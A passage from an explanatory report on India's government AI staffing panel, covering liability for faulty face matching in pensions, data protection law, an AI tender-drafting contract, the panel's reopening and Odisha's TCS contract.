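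Negligence may be hard to prove. An engineer who never tested the software on older faces was arguably careless. But panel staff work under a project lead from NeGD or the client, and if the lead overruled an engineer who warned that the threshold was too high, the engineer did nothing wrong. If people from two firms worked on the service, each firm can blame the other. One bidder wrote that NeGD had ruled out such mixed teams at its meeting with bidders, and asked for written confirmation. NeGD referred the bidder to the corrigendum, which contains no such rule.

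The firm's promise also covers NeGD and its staff but doesn't mention other public bodies, so a pension office that hired the engineer directly should add its own name to the order. NeGD might not know the service exists, though it would share responsibility if it had chosen the model and run it on its shared server.

The pension office stopped Savitri's payments, so it is the body she can hold to account. She can complain through the government's grievance portal or petition the High Court. The tender doesn't oblige the office to tell her that a face match was the reason, offer her another way to prove her identity, or compensate her for the missed months. If nobody was negligent, she bears the cost unless the office or a court decides otherwise.

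### Data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 assigns responsibility more clearly than the tender does, but its main provisions are not yet in force. MeitY issued the rules under the Act in mid-November 2025, days before the tender, and set an 18-month transition for most duties. Those duties are due to begin in May 2027, more than a year into the panel's two-year term.

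The Act places responsibility on the body that decides why and how to use personal data. In Savitri's case, that is the pension office, which can't pass the responsibility to a contractor by agreement. When the office uses personal data to make a decision about someone, it must ensure that the data is complete and accurate, and a twelve-year-old photo might well not meet that requirement.

Even so, the Act would not get Savitri her money back. The largest penalty, ₹250 crore, is for inadequate security, and the money goes to the government. The Act gives people no right to compensation or to have a human review an automated decision. An older provision allows compensation when a company's poor security causes a loss, but a wrong face match isn't a security failure, and the Act will abolish that provision.

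The state also gets several exemptions. The central government can exempt any public agency from the whole Act on grounds such as national security and public order. This matters for the panel because Innefu's customers include police and security agencies. Other public bodies can keep personal data when a company would have to erase it. In many cases, they can also use data they already hold to provide benefits without asking for consent again. They still have to meet standards on accuracy, security and necessity.

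The Internet Freedom Foundation and other critics argue that these exemptions leave people with the least protection against the body that holds the most data about them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, defended the exemptions in Parliament in 2023, saying that European law has more of them than India's. But the number of exemptions is a poor measure of their breadth, and the power to exempt an agency from the entire Act is very broad.

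The Act allows data to be sent abroad unless the government restricts it. NeGD's requirement is stricter, and it applies to the firms through their contract.

### AI policy and the delayed consultation paper

India has no general AI law. MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines, published on 5 November 2025, advised against one for the time being and relied on existing laws and voluntary measures. They proposed a national database of AI incidents, ways for people to complain, and liability based on each party's role, the care it took and the level of risk. In Savitri's case, this principle would divide responsibility between the firm and the pension office, but the guidelines aren't binding and don't say how to divide it.

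NeGD could have made the 2025 AI governance guidelines binding on the panel by contract. Its tender came out thirteen days after the guidelines, but cites "Responsible AI Guidelines" from 2023 and "AI Governance Guidelines" from 2024, and NeGD did not correct the dates in December. When a bidder asked which framework would apply, NeGD said firms should follow the government's guidelines and that individual requests might name a more specific framework. A ministry would do better to name the 2025 guidelines in its order.

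The government may issue more AI policy. Vaishnaw said on 8 October 2026 that MeitY would release a consultation paper on AI within a month. It was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry blamed the delay on recent advances in AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A consultation paper only invites comments, so releasing it on time would not have changed the panel's rules.

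### Earlier failures in public services

Savitri is a made-up example, but Indian governments have already cut off eligible people from benefits because of faulty software or data. Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika, which links records from different departments, to find households that were too well off for subsidised food. Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that the system had wrongly matched a poor widow's late husband to a car owner with a similar name, and she lost her rations. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check cancelled ration cards in person. By July 2022, officials had reviewed about 206,000 requests and found about 15,500 of the households (7.5%) eligible.

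Haryana stopped old-age pensions based on a family database that listed some living people as dead. Officials checked 63,353 of these cases and found that 44,050 of the pensioners, about 70%, were eligible. The state government said it had since corrected most of the records and restored the payments. In both states, officials stopped benefits before checking the cases, though neither system used facial recognition and Haryana's problem was bad data more than AI.

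Face matching has since spread to food aid. In July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development made it a condition for collecting take-home rations from government childcare centres, which serve young children and pregnant women. Workers there complained of old phones, weak signals and faces that the app did not recognise. The ministry defends the check as a way to stop rations from going to people who aren't entitled to them. That is a reasonable aim, but whether the check is worthwhile depends on how many eligible women it turns away as well as how many false claims it stops.

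In 2017, the authority that runs Aadhaar set a better model when it told welfare departments not to refuse benefits just because a fingerprint or other identity check had failed. A ministry could include the same rule in its order to a panel firm, requiring that a person review the case when a face doesn't match and that the pension continue until that person decides.

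## May to December 2026: the first project and the reopening of the panel

The first known contest among the panel firms began on 26 May 2026, about a month after the panel did. The buyer was NeGD itself, which wanted software to help officials write tenders. *RFQ for AI-BASED RFP AUTHORING TOOL* (2026), publicservicesmap.in's copy of the record on the government's tender portal, describes the contract as "turn-key", meaning the winner would have to deliver a finished system. The panel's own tender had asked only for staff.

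### How the system is meant to work

An official enters a project's requirements, and the system drafts a tender. According to Free Press Journal, it also recommends who should be eligible to bid, which clauses the contract should contain and how to score the bids. It draws on procurement rules and records of past purchases. It is meant to handle requests for proposals (which ask bidders for a plan and a price), requests for quotations (which ask mainly for a price) and expressions of interest (which test the market before a full tender).

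Suppose a state transport department wants a chatbot for bus passengers. An official enters the languages, the expected number of users and the length of the contract. The system might find earlier chatbot tenders, adapt a data-protection clause from one of them, suggest a minimum turnover for bidders, and flag that the draft has no penalty for downtime. The official then corrects the draft and approves it.

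The AI panel's tender, which had conflicting deadlines and experience requirements, would have been a good test of the new system. Software that cross-checks every figure in a document could find most such faults in minutes. NeGD wants the system to reduce the number of questions from bidders, which seems realistic for questions about mismatched figures. But bidders for the panel also asked whether the government wanted staff or whole projects, and drafting software can't make that decision for the buyer.

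A system that learns from old tenders could also copy leftover wording, such as the reference to law firms in the AI panel's integrity pact, into hundreds of new tenders.

### Why officials must approve the drafts

NeGD defined the system as a decision-support tool. Officials review and approve everything it produces, and they remain responsible for the result.

A tender determines who can compete for public money, and a small change can exclude many firms. When NeGD halved the turnover requirement for the AI panel in December 2025, it let in companies that its first draft would have kept out. A system working from older tenders might well have recommended the higher figure. A language model can also cite a rule that the finance ministry has since replaced, or one that never existed. If a losing bidder goes to court, an official has to explain why the tender contained a particular condition,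 and a software recommendation would be a poor justification.

The supplier could also have a conflict of interest, because all five firms that bid to build the system compete for other government contracts. If the winner's engineers can read live drafts while maintaining the software, they may learn about a tender before their rivals do, and if they can adjust the recommendations on eligibility, they could favour their own company. There is no evidence that any firm has done this or plans to. NeGD could reduce the risk by keeping the supplier's staff away from live drafts and recording every change to the recommendations, but the contract's terms on this are not public.

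NeGD's main target is to cut the time officials spend preparing tender documents by up to 80%. For example, a tender that takes 20 working days to prepare would take four. Free Press Journal gives no starting figure, and it is unclear whether the reduced time would include the official's review. The words "up to" also make the target easy to meet, since a system that saved 80% on one simple purchase and 20% on everything else would technically qualify.

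Even a full 80% cut in drafting time would shorten only part of the process. The competition for the AI panel took more than five months after NeGD published the tender, and faster drafting would not have changed that. A more consistent draft might have shortened the competition if it had prevented some of NeGD's corrections and some of its five postponements.

### Five bidders and one winner

NeGD ran a limited tender, which is open only to suppliers that the buyer invites. The portal record doesn't list the invited suppliers, but every known bidder was on the panel, so NeGD probably invited only the six panel firms.

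It first gave them 13 days to bid. On 8 June, less than three hours before the deadline, it published a one-week extension. Its answers to bidders' questions are dated 10 June. Bids closed on 15 June, and NeGD was due to open them the next day. Firms submitted technical proposals and prices in separate files. As with the panel, bidding was free.

In June, Free Press Journal reported that all five bidders, Cactus, CoRover, Innefu Labs, Kyndryl and NEC, had cleared the initial scrutiny. NeGD had therefore not yet eliminated anyone, although the newspaper called the five a shortlist and wrote that the competition had "narrowed significantly". TCS was missing most likely because it never bid. Its reasons are not public, although a company of that size might easily pass up a small contract.

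The five then faced qualification checks and a technical assessment, which Free Press Journal expected to be decisive. In July, Cactus won a contract for an "AI-powered platform" to support government departments, according to SamSearch, a website for government contractors, which summarised a Moneycontrol report of 24 August. The summary doesn't mention tender drafting, but this is very probably the same contract, because Cactus was one of the five bidders and the date fits. Cactus also has relevant experience, since it already sells software that checks and improves academic texts.

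The contract's value is not public, but a similar purchase in Madhya Pradesh gives a rough idea of the possible scale. On 16 April, the state's electronics corporation, MPSEDC, invited bids for software to prepare tenders and evaluate bids (*RFP for Selection of Agency for Deployment of Generative AI–Enabled Procurement Solution*, 2026). InfraLens' *Selection of Agency for Deployment of Generative AI Enabled Procurement Solution* (2026) estimates that contract's value at about ₹50 lakh, based on the deposit bidders had to pay. At the NeGD panel's average rate, ₹50 lakh would pay for five people for about three months. NeGD's system could cost several times as much if it has to serve many ministries and includes years of maintenance.

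The two governments began looking for very similar software within six weeks of each other. Madhya Pradesh could not have used the panel, which did not formally exist until 23 April, but a shared system might have saved one government the expense.

By early December the NeGD system had no public test results, launch date or user count. The 80% cut and the fall in bidders' questions are still only targets.

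### Competition instead of direct hiring

The firm that won the panel's first known project had to compete for it by submitting a technical proposal and a price, although ANI reported in July that the panel "allows direct engagement for projects", which would shorten procurement.

The panel may still have saved time. NeGD gave firms 20 days to bid, including the extension, while Madhya Pradesh's open tender gave them 49. NeGD also had only five bids to assess, compared with about 80 for the panel itself. The award came in July, between five and nine weeks after NeGD's call in May, which is slower than picking a firm from a list but much faster than the original competition.

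The contract is harder to reconcile with the panel's rules, because NeGD had refused in December 2025 to add project-based work. Five months later it asked for a system that one firm would design, build, install and maintain. NeGD may have concluded that hiring contract staff was the wrong way to buy this product, because no single firm would have had to fix it.

The common rate card couldn't determine the price either, because it has no rate for a finished system. NeGD asked for a separate price file, so the firms presumably competed on price again. NeGD may have required them to calculate their labour at the card's rates, but the public record does not include the price form.

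One contract is too little evidence to conclude that ministries prefer competitions to direct hiring. Tenders leave a record on the government's portal, but a ministry that asks the panel for two data engineers need not publish anything. Ministries could have placed dozens of such orders, even though the tender-drafting system was the first project the press noticed.

NeGD also looked outside the panel for some of its own staff. Its list of closed tenders includes one, open for bids from 1 to 20 June, for people to set up and run OpenForge 3.0, a new version of the government's code-sharing site. The work may not have involved AI. The panel covers only twelve roles, and a site like OpenForge also needs web developers and support staff, so the separate tender is not a sign that NeGD was unhappy with the six firms.

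### The second intake

NeGD reopened the panel in August 2026, four months after it started, under the clause that it had added to the tender in January. SamSearch's account of the terms makes the second intake look much like the first, apart from the price:

| | First intake | Second intake |
|---|---|---|
| Bids due | 27 January 2026 | 7 September 2026 |
| Technical pass mark | 75 out of 100 | 75 out of 100 |
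| Price | Each firm made an offer, and the lowest total set the rate card | Firms must accept the existing rate card |
| Penalties, guarantees and contract terms | Set by the amended tender | The same |
| End of term | April 2028 | April 2028 |

NeGD planned to open the technical bids on 8 September. The new firms would join the original six, not replace them.

Pricing was simpler for newcomers than it had been in the first round. They could decide whether the rates were acceptable before spending time on a bid, although they could not change them.

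The new firms also get less time to earn back the cost of bidding. NeGD took 86 days to go from the January deadline to the start of the panel. At the same pace, the new firms would have joined in early December with less than 17 months left, compared with two years for the original six. The possible extra year would help both groups equally.

According to SamSearch, the reopening is meant to enlarge the pool of suppliers and speed up projects. NeGD has not said publicly why it thought six firms were too few, and whether the reopening will work depends partly on the reason. If ministries were asking for more people than the six could recruit, extra firms would help. If the six were struggling to find architects at Innefu's rates, newcomers bound by the same rates would probably struggle too, unless they already had suitable people waiting for work. NeGD may also have wanted particular skills,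 such as reading scanned forms.

The second intake could also help explain the results of the first. A firm that had narrowly missed the pass mark in the spring had a reason to apply again, especially if it had since finished another AI project, but one that had turned down the rates had much less reason because the rates had not changed. If Deloitte or Fractal Analytics joined the panel, that would suggest the rates had not been the obstacle. But by early December, neither a list of new members nor the number of bids was public.

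SamSearch mentions that the firms might supply staff, supply a project team, or carry out turn-key projects. Turn-key projects go beyond what NeGD told bidders in December 2025, but they fit the tender-drafting contract, and NeGD had already used the phrase "Project Delivery" in its register entry for the panel. NeGD may have widened the panel in practice, or in the August document itself. SamSearch says only that such projects "may be needed", which is too vague to settle this. The penalties and liability limits in the amended tender were written for staff, so a ministry planning to order a complete system should ask NeGD which terms would apply.

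### Odisha's ₹122.6 crore contract

On 8 September 2026 TCS announced that it had won a ₹122.6 crore contract from the eastern state of Odisha for about six years of work. This is the largest AI-related government contract that a panel firm is known to have won in these months, but it very probably had nothing to do with the panel. Business Standard's *TCS secures bid to build AI-enabled digital governance platform for Odisha Government* (2026) gives the same value but repeats the company's announcement, so it is not independent confirmation.

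TCS will build the third version of the Odisha State Workflow Automation System, which officials use to pass files to one another, approve them and look up old records. The state began using it in 2009 in place of paper files. It now serves more than 4,600 offices and nearly 50,000 people. The new version adds support for the Odia language, better access from phones and "AI-enabled capabilities". TCS doesn't explain what the AI will do, and most of the contract may well be for ordinary software.

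Neither TCS nor Business Standard mentions NeGD or its panel, and the terms look different from those of a panel order. Odisha is buying a system at a total price, and TCS is basing it on its own product, DigiBOLT. The work would run until about 2032, long after the panel expires. NeGD had told bidders that government bodies could hold their own tenders outside the panel's rules, and Odisha appears to have done that.

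At the panel's average rate, the contract's ₹122.6 crore would pay for about 50 people for six years. Odisha could in theory have hired and directed such a team itself, but it would have needed managers able to run a large software project and would have carried most of the risk if the new version failed. It chose a supplier that had built the first two versions and knew the system. That is a sensible choice for software that 50,000 people use every day, though it makes the state more dependent on one company.

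### Other orders

No public record shows how many people the six firms have placed in government offices, which ministries have asked for them or how much those ministries have paid. NeGD may not have a complete count of direct orders, but it should know how many requests have gone through its own office. It could publish that number without revealing anything confidential about the projects.

CoRover's national AI assistant and its military AI laboratory are separate projects, and neither is known to have started with a request to the panel for staff. A place on the panel may have helped a firm's reputation with the customers for such projects, but that would be very hard to measure.

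The government has plenty of potential AI work. The Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the central ministries, has collected 762 problems that AI might help to solve, from 62 ministries and departments. EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) reported in October that the government had set no date for turning the list into working projects. By August, public bodies had 62 AI prototypes and 20 systems in use, according to a separate government factsheet that the article cites.

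If one in ten of the 762 problems led to a one-year order for a lead and two engineers, the panel would have to supply about 230 people. At ₹10 lakh a month for each team, they would cost roughly ₹91 crore before tax. TCS alone could probably find enough engineers, but the 76 leads would be harder to find at a fixed price. The list is not tied to the panel, so a ministry could instead hold its own tender, use its existing IT supplier or decide that its problem doesn't need AI.
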